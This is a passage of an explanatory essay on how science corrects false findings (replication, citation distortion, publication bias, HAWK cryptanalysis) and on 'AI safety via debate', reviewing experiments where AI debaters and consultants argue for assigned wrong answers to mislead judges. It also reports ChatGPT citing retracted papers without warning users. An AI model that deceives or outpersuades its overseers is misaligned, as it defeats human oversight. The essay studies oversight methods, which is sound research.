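A replication can miss a real effect. Suppose researchers recruit enough people to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one in the original paper. If the real effect is only half that size, as is typical in the table above, their chance of detecting it falls to about 37%, so most such replications would fail.

The higher a replication's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real effect, the more its failure should change a reader's mind. A reader who gives a finding a 50% chance of being true should lower this to about 9% if a replication with 90% power fails, but only to about 39% if the replication had 37% power. In Camerer and colleagues' 2018 project, eight of the 21 findings failed to replicate. These failures are strong evidence against the findings because the team kept adding participants until they had 90% power to detect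 an effect half the original size.

A replication may also fail because it differs from the original study in some way that matters. Gilbert and colleagues (2016) complained that the Open Science Collaboration had replaced a question to Israelis about military service with a question to Americans about a honeymoon. Such differences probably explain some failures, but not most. In a later project, Many Labs 2, Klein and colleagues (2018) tried to replicate 28 findings with samples from 36 countries and territories. Only 15 replicated, and the results varied little from place to place. If local differences were the main cause of failure, the same finding should have replicated in some places and failed in others.

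A successful replication is not proof of truth either, since repeating a badly designed experiment can repeat its error.

Truth can also have an advantage in science when only 50% of findings replicate. Suppose researchers test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true. Their tests detect half of the true ones and wrongly confirm 5% of the false ones, and journals publish all the positive results and only those. The journals then contain 50 true findings and 45 false ones. Yet a true hypothesis had a 50% chance of being published, compared with 5% for a false one, which is a truth advantage of 45 percentage points. Nearly half of the published findings are false because 900 of the 1,000 hypotheses were false to begin with. The same calculation applies to screening large numbers of proposals from people or AI systems.

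### Citations of findings that failed

Citations are a rough measure of which findings other researchers choose to build on. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2021), by Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy, compared citations for 80 papers from the 2015, 2016 and 2018 replication projects. The papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that succeeded (a figure also given in UC San Diego's *A New Replication Crisis*), or about 16 more a year. For papers in *Nature* and *Science*, Times Higher Education puts the gap at 38 to 44 citations a year.

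Few of those citations seem to have come from critics discussing the failure. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that only 12% of the citations made after a failed replication acknowledged it, and that the citation gap did not change once the failure was public.

They suggest that reviewers apply lower standards to interesting results. Experts, including traders in prediction markets, can often predict which findings will replicate, so the reviewers probably had some idea which papers were weak. The Open Science Collaboration's data fit this explanation, because more surprising original results were less likely to replicate. Novelty may therefore help false findings in journals much as Vosoughi and colleagues thought it helped false rumours on Twitter.

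The size of the citation gap is uncertain. A few famous papers collect a large share of all citations, and the *Nature* and *Science* comparison covers eight failed papers and 13 successful ones. A single failed paper with 320 extra citations a year would raise the average for the failed group by 40. Big Think's *Studies likely to be wrong have 153 more citations* also quotes a contrary 2020 analysis, which found that failed papers circulate "as quickly as replicating papers". Even equal circulation would count against the idea that science favours truth, since researchers who could recognise sound findings should cite them more.

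### After a failed replication or a retraction

Von Hippel (2022) tracked citations of 98 of the psychology papers that the Open Science Collaboration had retested. A failed replication reduced later citations by only 5–9% compared with a successful one, which was not statistically distinguishable from no reduction. Fewer than 3% of the articles that cited an original study also cited the attempt to replicate it. Most citing authors may not have known about the attempt, because the results for all 100 studies appeared in one paper.

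That excuse is weaker for the four findings that Hardwicke and colleagues (2021) examined. In each case, many laboratories had jointly repeated a prominent psychology study and strongly contradicted its result. Afterwards, favourable citations of the original fell slightly and unfavourable ones rose slightly. Most articles that cited the original didn't mention the replication. Of those that did and still cited the original favourably, only about half offered any defence of it. Scientists are entitled to reject a replication, but in a contest of arguments they have to say why.

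Retraction is a much clearer signal, because the journal itself withdraws the paper, but it can come late. For COVID-19 research, the median time to retraction was 139 days for journal papers and 29 days for preprints, which are posted before peer review (Science Chronicle, 2025). Researchers had cited a 2025 paper on ChatGPT's benefits for students hundreds of times before its publisher retracted it (Computing, *Publisher withdraws study claiming ChatGPT boosts learning*).

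People who use a retracted paper often don't learn that it was retracted. Hsiao and Schneider (2021) examined 13,252 passages in biomedical papers that cited a retracted article after its retraction. Only 5.4% of the passages acknowledged the retraction. AI systems can also refer to retracted papers without warning their users. Weikuan Gu, a medical researcher at the University of Tennessee, and colleagues asked ChatGPT questions based on 21 retracted papers about medical imaging. Its answers referred to retracted papers in five cases and advised caution in only three, according to a report in the AI Incident Database.

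### How citation can create authority

A false claim can gain support even if nobody produces new evidence for it. *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (Greenberg, 2009) traced this process for a claim about inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. The claim was that patients' muscles produce beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, and that it injures them. Greenberg mapped all 242 English-language papers in the PubMed database that discussed the claim, and the 675 citations between them.

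The process began with biased citation. Among the early papers with relevant data, four supported the claim and six weakened or contradicted it, but the four supportive papers received 94% of the citations to this evidence. A newcomer who followed the references would have had little chance of finding the other six papers.

Review articles and other papers without data of their own then repeated the claim, and later papers cited those papers. Greenberg calls this amplification. If four reviews cite one experiment, and five later papers each cite all four reviews, there are 20 citation paths from the later papers back to the evidence, all ending at the same experiment. Greenberg counted more than 220,000 citation paths supporting the beta amyloid claim.

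Finally, some papers offered the claim as a hypothesis, and later papers cited them as if they had established it as fact. Greenberg found the same distortions in grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, so the inflated claim also helped researchers get money for more work on it.

Greenberg studied one claim, chosen because its support looked suspect, so the case can't show how common the process is. It does show that each step can consist of individually accurate references, since the four supportive papers existed and reported supportive data. This is selective use of true facts, like the one-sided news articles that Allen and colleagues tested, but here many authors selected the facts and none of them had to intend to mislead.

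### How unpublished results turn a false claim into a fact

Careful readers who cite everything they can find may still be misled if journals reject studies that find no effect. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues built a mathematical model of this in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (2016). In the model, scientists test a claim repeatedly, and journals publish all the positive results but only some of the negative ones. After each publication, the scientific community revises its confidence in the claim without accounting for unpublished results. Once confidence gets close enough to 100%, the community treats the claim as a fact and stops testing it.

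Suppose a test has an 80% chance of a positive result if the claim is true and a 5% chance if it is false. A positive result should then multiply the odds on the claim by 0.80/0.05 = 16. A negative one should divide them by 0.95/0.20 = 4.75. If readers begin with even odds and see *k* positive and *m* negative results, they end up with odds of

$$\text{odds} = \frac{16^k}{4.75^m}$$

If 100 teams test a false claim, on average five will get a positive result by chance and 95 will get a negative one. The table shows what readers will believe if journals publish all five positive results and some of the negative ones.

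| Negative results published (out of 95) | Readers' confidence in the false claim |
|---|---|
| 4 | 99.95% |
| 8 | 80% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 12 | 0.8% |
| 95 | practically zero |

With these error rates, confidence in a false claim tends to rise if journals publish fewer than about 9% of negative results and to fall if they publish more. The outcome changes completely over a narrow range of publication rates. Nissen and colleagues conclude that false claims will often be accepted as facts unless journals publish enough of the negative results.

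True claims still have some advantage in this model because they gain acceptance sooner. If journals published no negative results, three positive results would raise confidence in a claim above 99.9%. Researchers would need an average of about four tests to get three positive results for a true claim and 60 for a false one. With enough testing, however, both would be accepted.

Readers could correct for this selection if they knew how journals chose which results to publish. In the first row of the table, five of the nine published results (56%) are positive although the claim is false. With the same publication rates, about 99% of the published results would be positive if the claim were true. Readers should then multiply the odds that the claim is true by only 0.99/0.56, or about 1.8, for each published positive result, instead of 16, and divide the odds by about 43 for each published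 negative result. The same five positive and four negative papers would convince them that the claim was false. In practice, readers rarely know how many studies are missing, and researchers can raise the 5% error rate by trying different analyses until one is positive.

Nissen and colleagues found that, in their model, true and false claims become easier to tell apart if negative results get easier to publish as a claim approaches acceptance. Negative results plausibly do get easier to publish, since a study that contradicts something everyone believes is more interesting than one that contradicts an obscure conjecture. But easier publication only gets these results into print. In the four cases that Hardwicke and colleagues studied, most later authors didn't cite the contradictory results that journals had published.

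### Whether reforms have helped

In science's defense, scientists ran all these replication projects themselves, and many fields have since changed their methods. The best-known reform is preregistration, in which researchers record their hypothesis and planned analysis before they see the data. This makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the one that worked. Some journals go further with registered reports, where they review the plan and agree to publish the study whatever the results.

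Registered reports do seem to get negative results published. Scheel and colleagues (2021) found that 96% of ordinary psychology papers that tested a hypothesis reported support for it, compared with 44% of registered reports. Researchers may choose registered reports for riskier ideas, which would exaggerate the difference. Even so, a literature in which more than half the results are negative is far from the conditions under which false claims often become accepted as fact in Nissen and colleagues' model.

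There is little evidence on whether the reforms have raised replication rates. The most encouraging study, by Protzko and colleagues (2023), followed 16 new findings from four laboratories that used preregistration, large samples and other good practices, and reported that 86% of the replications succeeded. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper in 2024, partly because the authors had wrongly stated that their main analysis was preregistered. The retraction removes the main direct evidence that these practices work, though it doesn't show that they fail. It was also a success for scientific criticism, since other researchers noticed the problem and the journal acted within a year.

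SCORE can't settle the matter, because the papers it retested date from 2018 or earlier, when preregistration was still fairly rare. A separate SCORE study tested whether researchers could get the same numbers from the same data, and found that their success was strongly related to transparency, according to WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*. Sharing data and code lets outsiders find mistakes, but careful researchers may also be more willing to share, so sharing may explain only part of the relationship.

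### Errors that anyone can check

Corrections spread much faster where a critic can prove a claim wrong. In the summer of 2026, cryptographers faced one false and one true claim about HAWK within about a month. HAWK was a proposed method for signing digital messages, meant to withstand future quantum computers. In May, after 18 months of evaluating it as a possible standard, the US standards agency NIST advanced HAWK and eight other candidates to the third round, as it announced in *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026).

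On 25 June, Nelson and colleagues published an argument that an attacker could recover HAWK's secret keys in polynomial time, which would mean that longer keys gave little protection. The argument depended on four assumptions, which they acknowledged they had not tested. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, Saarinen (2026) describes spending 48 hours with AI models turning the attack into working code. The attack succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts at a very small key size and in none of 51 attempts at double that size.

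The second count is weak evidence on its own, because at the earlier success rate, 51 attempts would have produced only about 0.35 successes. Saarinen's other measurement was more damaging. If the argument was right, doubling the size should have multiplied the work by about eight, but a quantity closely tied to the work rose about 361-fold. Saarinen traced the problem to the fourth assumption and published the refutation on 5 July. By the end of the month, Cong Ling, one of the attack's inventors, had told NIST's public forum that the assumption was invalid.

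The true claim came from the AI company Anthropic, which announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a different attack after 60 hours of work with one researcher. The attack uses a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics and halves the effective key length. For the smallest version, it reduced the expected number of steps needed to find a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Longer keys would restore the security but make HAWK too inefficient to compete. Its designers withdrew it on 29 July.

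HAWK's designers had more than a day to consider the attack, because Anthropic sent it to them in June. Still, they gave up years of their own work within weeks of seeing the evidence, while psychologists went on citing refuted studies for years. The difference comes more from the evidence than from the people. Anyone could run Anthropic's code on a small version of HAWK and see whether it recovered the key. The result was almost completely demonstrable, and the designers' interest in the opposite answer made no difference.

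Being able to demonstrate the flaw once it was found didn't help anyone find it sooner, though. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Léo Ducas, one of its designers, says in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) that three or four earlier attacks had come very close. A human researcher reached similar results later in the week of Anthropic's announcement. So the experts might have found the flaw without AI, but until someone found it, their failure looked just like evidence that HAWK was secure.

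An even quicker correction happened in mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 preprints by an unreleased AI model, reporting progress on 372 problems. The next day it withdrew three of them over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated the argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI withdrew the dependent papers along with the faulty one, whereas in Greenberg's network weak evidence kept its authority as other papers built on it. The three withdrawals don't establish an error rate for the whole collection, since mathematicians could hardly have read the other 719 papers in a day.

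A computer can do some of this checking. Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed logical rules, so it would reject a proof with a sign error that breaks the argument. The need for such checking is growing. Saarinen notes that some cryptography papers now have 50 pages of proofs in appendices that reviewers don't have to read.

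But the computer checks only that the proof establishes the statement as written. The cryptographer Matthew Green warns in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that experts often have to check whether that statement is the right one. For example, a proof that a signature scheme is safe from attackers who have never seen a signature could pass every test and be worthless in practice, because real attackers see many signatures.

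Some technical claims are much harder to check than HAWK's weakness. Anthropic's model found a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the standard cipher that protects much of the internet's traffic. The attack would still take about 2⁸⁹ operations, so nobody can run it to see whether it works. Green is not convinced that the improvement would survive once someone worked out all the details. Anthropic reports that the model found the attack in a week, and that two of the company's researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

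## AI debate about a text the judge cannot read

Anyone who wants to know whether the faster AES attack works must follow a long technical argument or trust someone who has. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way to judge answers that are too hard to check directly.

Two AI systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a set limit. A human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The game is zero-sum, so each system does best by exposing flaws in its opponent's case. Developers would train a model by having it play this game against copies of itself, as others have trained programs to play Go. After training, users would need only the model's opening answer, because the model should have learned to give answers that survive a challenge.

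Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of argument and never covers the beaches or the weather. But if both debaters are skilled, each chooses the replies most likely to win, so the result is also evidence about the arguments they left out.

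The proposal rests on the assumption that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may be true in some settings and false in others.

### How a weak judge could settle hard problems

Complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them, offers some support. A judge with limited time can solve some problems alone and can check many more if given the solution, just as checking a completed sudoku is easier than completing one. Irving and colleagues proved that, with two ideal debaters, such a judge can settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with memory that grows moderately with the size of the question, though it may need an enormous amount of time.

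Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 82,025 primes below 1,048,576 (2²⁰). Suppose a debater claims that there are 82,026. The debater must say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. These two figures must add up to 82,026, so at least one is wrong, and the opponent points to a wrong one. The debater must split that half in the same way, and so on. After 20 rounds a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done 20 additions and one test instead of a million tests, and doubling the range would add only one round.

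The judge in this example never makes a mistake, and the honest debater always knows which half is wrong. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) notes that the original framework may require the honest side to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. It presents protocols in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number, even if the liar uses exponentially many. This makes honest debate computationally feasible, but it doesn't show that people can judge the arguments. Irving and colleagues call their own result an analogy.

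Debate also needs some facts that neither side can fake. Irving and colleagues note that two debaters can't usefully argue about a coin flip if nobody reveals the coin. In their small experiment, debaters argued about which digit an image showed, and revealed a few of its pixels to a simple image classifier that acted as judge. The debaters could lie about the digit but not about the pixels. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

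### Debating a story

Later experiments replaced the image with a story. Most use QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts, many of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. In the standard version, only the debaters can read the story. One debater must defend the right answer and the other a tempting wrong one. They may quote short passages, and software checks that each quotation matches the text.

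One question in Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, asks for the main concern of an alien ship that has trapped some people. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to the bounty hunters who are after them. The writer defending the right answer quoted the ship's machine begging a passenger not to hurt himself, because its masters would be displeased. The opposing writer quoted the same lines and argued that bounty hunters typically want their captives unharmed. A reply for the right answer then quoted the machine's assurance that its masters "merely wish to question and examine you".

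Every quotation was genuine, so verifying them couldn't settle the question. The debater defending the right answer also said that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The judge couldn't confirm this from quotations, but the opposing debater had every reason to quote any mention that would disprove it. A judge can therefore learn something from what a debater fails to quote. The same claim from a lone adviser would deserve less trust, because nobody would be looking for a passage that contradicts it.

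### Early failures and the first success

The first experiments found no benefit from the arguments. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with each story. On about half of the questions, accuracy was 68% with the story alone, 73% when workers also saw selected quotations, and 72% when they saw both quotations and an argument for each answer. The alien-ship experiment added counter-arguments and gave 16 judges five minutes per decision. They were right 74.8% of the time with quotations alone and 72.2% after reading both rounds of arguments, a difference that could be due to chance.

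In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) took away the judges' access to the story and recruited better debaters, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Judges could ask questions and chose when to stop. They were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, where the adviser's assigned answer was right half the time. The gap is only just statistically significant. The team also added consultancy months after the debates had begun, so the two sets of judgements aren't perfectly comparable.

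Debates were also shorter than consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds instead of 4.0, and they revealed 3.5% of the story instead of 5.8%. In 52% of the consultancies that misled a judge, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In a debate, the opponent could supply that evidence. This directly supports the idea that an opponent protects listeners from the selective use of true facts.

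When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, the advantage of debate disappeared. GPT-4 repeated itself, made poor use of the story, and was bad at lying. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, compared with 60% when a human consultant did. They were right 74% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the right answer.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got better results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and another copy that hadn't seen the story picked the most persuasive one.

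| Experiment | Debaters | Judges | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% | |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% | |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Without help, the AI judge did no better than chance, so it evidently didn't remember the stories from its training. Human judges did equally well whether they could question the debaters or only read a finished transcript. They were also more accurate when they were more confident. When Khan and colleagues discarded judgements made with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of those.

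Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, extended the test to nine sets of questions, three of which relied on a text hidden from the judge. On those three, debate beat both consultancy and an unaided judge, except when the judge was the weakest model, Gemma 7B. But every judge did best when the researchers gave it the text. On most of the other six sets, which hid nothing from the judge, debate had little or no advantage over asking the judge directly.

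### What happens when persuaders get stronger

An oversight method for advanced AI should keep working as the systems become more persuasive. Khan and colleagues tested this with a tournament between 20 debaters built from four language models. Debaters won more easily with the right answer than with the wrong one, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. When each debater faced a copy of itself, the judge was more accurate when the pair was more persuasive. In consultancy, by contrast, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate.

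Part of the decline in accuracy under consultancy follows from the design. The consultant argues for the right answer exactly half the time, so a judge who always agrees is right half the time. A judge who agrees 90% of the time can't be right more than 60% of the time, even if every disagreement is justified. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes this mechanism in the same data, noting that judges agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result. In a debate, agreeing more with one side means agreeing less with the other, so greater persuasiveness doesn't push accuracy towards 50% in this way.

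Selecting the best of several arguments is only a substitute for training a debater. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B. At each turn the model wrote two alternative speeches, the researchers continued the debate from each, and training favoured the speech that left the judge more confident in the side it argued for. The researchers never told the model which answers were correct, but judge accuracy on 433 questions still rose by 4 percentage points. The debaters also quoted 96% more words than before.

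Training also made consultants more convincing, but it did not change the judge's accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues had trained their judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, to expect the consultant to be wrong half the time. That probably prevented the decline in accuracy that Khan and colleagues saw, since Khan's judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time.

Using stronger debaters is less certain to help than using two debaters. Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters improved accuracy only slightly, and that extra rounds and choosing the best of four arguments did not improve it. The gap in skill between the judge and the debaters also matters. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that Engels and colleagues (2025) compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate at a given gap in skill, but success fell in all four games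 as the supervised system became stronger.

### Evidence or refutation

Debate could help because debaters expose each other's lies, or merely because the judge sees both sides' evidence. To distinguish these explanations, Arnesen and colleagues tested two new versions of consultancy. In one, the judge scored the case for each answer separately, and the researchers averaged the scores. In the other, the judge read both cases together, but neither advocate had seen the other's.

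| What the judge saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| A case for one answer | 68% |
| A case for each answer, scored separately | 72% |
| Both cases together, without replies | 75% |
| A debate with replies | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point gap between consultancy and debate therefore appeared without any refutation. The judge was as accurate after one-round debates, which left no chance to reply, as after two-round debates. Arnesen and colleagues found little evidence that refutation influenced the judge, but they think debate's small remaining advantage may come from training against an opponent.

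The arguments may even make judges less accurate. Khan and colleagues compared debates that used only quotations, only arguments, or both. Their AI judge did best with quotations alone and worst with arguments alone. Parrish and colleagues' failure to find a benefit from debate fits this pattern. They compared quotations plus arguments with quotations alone, so any benefit had to come from the arguments. Michael and colleagues did find a benefit, partly because they compared debate with a single adviser, who controlled which quotations the judge saw.

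So these experiments give good reason to think that competition brings out useful evidence. They are a much weaker test of whether it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, an assumption the 2018 proposal depends on.

### When nobody can verify the evidence

A genuine quotation lets the honest debater demonstrate part of the answer. Khan and colleagues warn that without it, the dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge could not find out. They suggest that other debates could rely on trusted publications, experimental data or simulations. But people also need advice about forecasts, business strategy and the side effects of new technology, where no document contains the answer and much of the relevant knowledge is hard to cite.

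Verification also checks only the words, not their meaning. In the alien-ship debate, both sides used the same sentence to support different conclusions. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* describes this framing problem. An opponent can offer a better interpretation, but the judge must still choose between the two interpretations.

The stories are also an unusually favourable test for the honest side. Researchers selected questions on which careful readers agreed, and the judge could have answered most of them by reading the text. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that hiding information leaves the judge's reasoning ability intact. A person supervising a much more capable system might have every relevant document and still not understand the answer. The experiments therefore test whether debate can help a judge who lacks information, but leave open whether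 it can help one who is much less capable than the debaters.

Dishonest debaters may also have been weaker than future ones. Developers had trained the AI debaters to be honest, and Khan and colleagues found that the debaters often conceded when defending a wrong answer. They conceded less often when the wrong answers were more tempting.

### Whether consultancy is a fair comparison

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of training on human ratings, in which the model argues persuasively without regard to the truth. In half the trials, the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer. Real AI advisers are wrong less often than that on many questions, so Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline.

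They also tried open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it chooses. In the hidden-text tasks, the adviser chose correctly on 88% of questions, and judges were more accurate with it than in a debate where one side could also choose its answer. But judges believed the adviser almost as readily when it was wrong, and they were much better at noticing mistakes when an opponent argued the other side.

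An opponent can therefore help the judge catch wrong answers and still lower the judge's average accuracy. If an adviser is right 88% of the time, a judge who loses one point of accuracy on its right answers because of the debate must gain more than seven points on its wrong ones to break even (0.88 ÷ 0.12 ≈ 7.3). A user who wants a good answer now might reasonably prefer the adviser alone. Kenton and colleagues argue that catching errors matters more in training, because rewarding a wrong answer can reinforce it.

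### Measuring the reward for honesty

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that researchers should measure how much a method rewards honesty instead of how accurate the judge is. They run each question twice, once with the system arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. Their measure, the agent score difference, is

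$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\text{true}} - \log p_{\text{false}}$$

Here *p*_true is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after the system argues for it, and *p*_false is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after the system argues for that one. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is about 0.29, and the system gains by being honest. If the difference were negative, the system would gain by lying.

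A judge's accuracy can be misleading. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to defend the right answer more than 90% of the time, so a judge who believed everything it was told would be over 90% accurate. But that judge would believe a lie just as readily, so the agent score difference would be zero, which correctly reflects that the method gives the model no reason to be honest.

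Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and no hidden text. By the formula they give, their score is twice the difference between the two probabilities, so halving it gives the truth advantage in percentage points.

| Method | Agent score difference | Truth advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 | 68 to 71 points |
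| Judge alone | 1.24 | 62 points |
| One argument for one answer | 1.23 | 61 points |
| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 | 14 to 18 points |

Debate beat consultancy by more than 50 points but beat the judge's unaided opinion by only 7 to 9. With consultancy as the only baseline, debate would have looked far more useful than it was. Consultancy did much worse than a single argument with no conversation, which suggests that this judge's questions gave the consultant more opportunities to mislead it.

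Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also say that earlier experiments made an incorrect comparison by using judge accuracy. That criticism is too strong for the hidden-text studies, because if a consultant argues for each answer equally often and the judge picks a winner, the truth advantage is 2*a* − 1, where *a* is the judge's accuracy, just as in debate. For the AI judge in Khan and colleagues' experiment, the advantage was 52 points in debate, 8 in consultancy and −4 with no help. The new measure matters more when advisers choose their own side or when judges report probabilities. Like accuracy, it is an average, so it can obscure questions on which lying is the better strategy, and its designers suggest reporting the worst cases too.

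### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Some recent experiments study how debaters persuade. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) used QuALITY again, with the stories hidden from the judge, and evolved debate strategies to be persuasive. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) gives debaters instructions that fix the evidence and conclusion of each turn and control the style separately, so the experimenters can change how a debater presents a case without changing the facts, which wasn't possible in the earlier experiments.

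*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses no hidden text. The judge sees the whole problem and a stronger model's proposed answer, and a critic helps the judge decide whether that answer is correct. This setup removes two of the features that favoured debate in the earlier experiments, because the judge can't rely on quotations from a hidden source and the consultant in the comparison no longer has to defend an assigned falsehood.

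## AI debate when the judge has prior beliefs or must check the reasoning

The judges in the story experiments had no opinion about the alien ship before the debate began. People who judge claims about vaccines or the climate often already have an opinion, and they may side with whichever debater agrees with them. The task is also different when the judge can read everything the debaters can. Debaters then have no missing quotations to supply, so they can help only by pointing the judge to the mistake in an answer.

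### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

In 2025, researchers tested the effect of prior beliefs using true-or-false claims about COVID-19, such as that hydroxychloroquine consistently helps hospital patients. As judges, they recruited 34 Americans with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. GPT-4o played the consultant and both debaters in three-round sessions. It could cite web pages, including misinformation sites that supported the false verdict.

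There were 448 sessions of each kind, and a judge who guessed would have been right about half the time.

| Judges | Consultancy | Debate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | about 56% | about 71% | +15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 64.3% | 69.0% | +4.7 points |

The sceptics' improvement was not statistically significant, so we can't conclude that debate helped them. The gap between their gain and the mainstream judges' larger gain could also be due to chance. Mainstream judges improved more, mainly because they had done so badly with a single adviser. After debates, the two groups were about equally accurate.

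Debate also made the judges' confidence more realistic. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the judge was right, 0 if not). Lower is better, and someone who said 50% every time would score 0.25. Debate improved the average score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser, worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, a worse score than saying 50% every time.

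However, the design favoured debate. All 68 people took part in consultancy first, and the researchers then chose 51 of them to judge debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These more capable and more practised judges would probably have scored higher even if debate were no better. Debate also beat consultancy for AI judges, by 19 points for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, which is some reassurance. GPT-4o did best when the researchers gave it a human participant's background and beliefs, judging 78.5% of debates correctly, compared with 70.1% for the people.

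### Unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, an October 2026 study that built on the COVID-19 experiment, used ten scientific topics on which few people have firm opinions. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. In one question, judges had to decide what the United States did about supersonic airliners in the 1970s. The correct answer was that it banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will tend to choose the false answer. About half of the human judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

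Of the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, 38 were right beforehand (41.3%) and 53 afterwards (57.6%). In the consultancy group of 80, the number fell from 41 to 39. The people who changed their minds show the difference more clearly:

| | Wrong at first, then switched to right | Right at first, then switched to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
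| Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

A single adviser was about as likely to mislead judges as to correct them, while debate corrected many more judges than it misled. This is good evidence that the truth had an advantage in the debates. The practical value of that advantage is less clear, because the judges started below the 50% expected from guessing, and with only 92 of them, a final score of 57.6% could still be luck. The nine-point gap between the final scores with debate and with a single adviser could also be luck. Among the 45 judges who began with a mistaken belief about the topic, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most of them still chose the false statement.

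Consultancy again produced unjustified confidence. It raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without improving accuracy, while debate raised confidence from 58 to 68.

Combining judges' votes helped somewhat. When the researchers sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took a majority vote, the groups' accuracy was 62.5%, or 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. But when other judges discussed the question after reading the debate, their accuracy barely changed (63.0% before and 62.2% after). Unlike someone who has solved the Linda problem, nobody in these groups could show the others what American aviation policy had been 50 years earlier.

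The AI judges knew most of the answers already, and debate did much less for them.

| AI judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. A judge that would answer correctly without the debate gains little from the honest debater but can still be misled by the dishonest one. Gemma, the smallest model in the table, ended up no better than chance.

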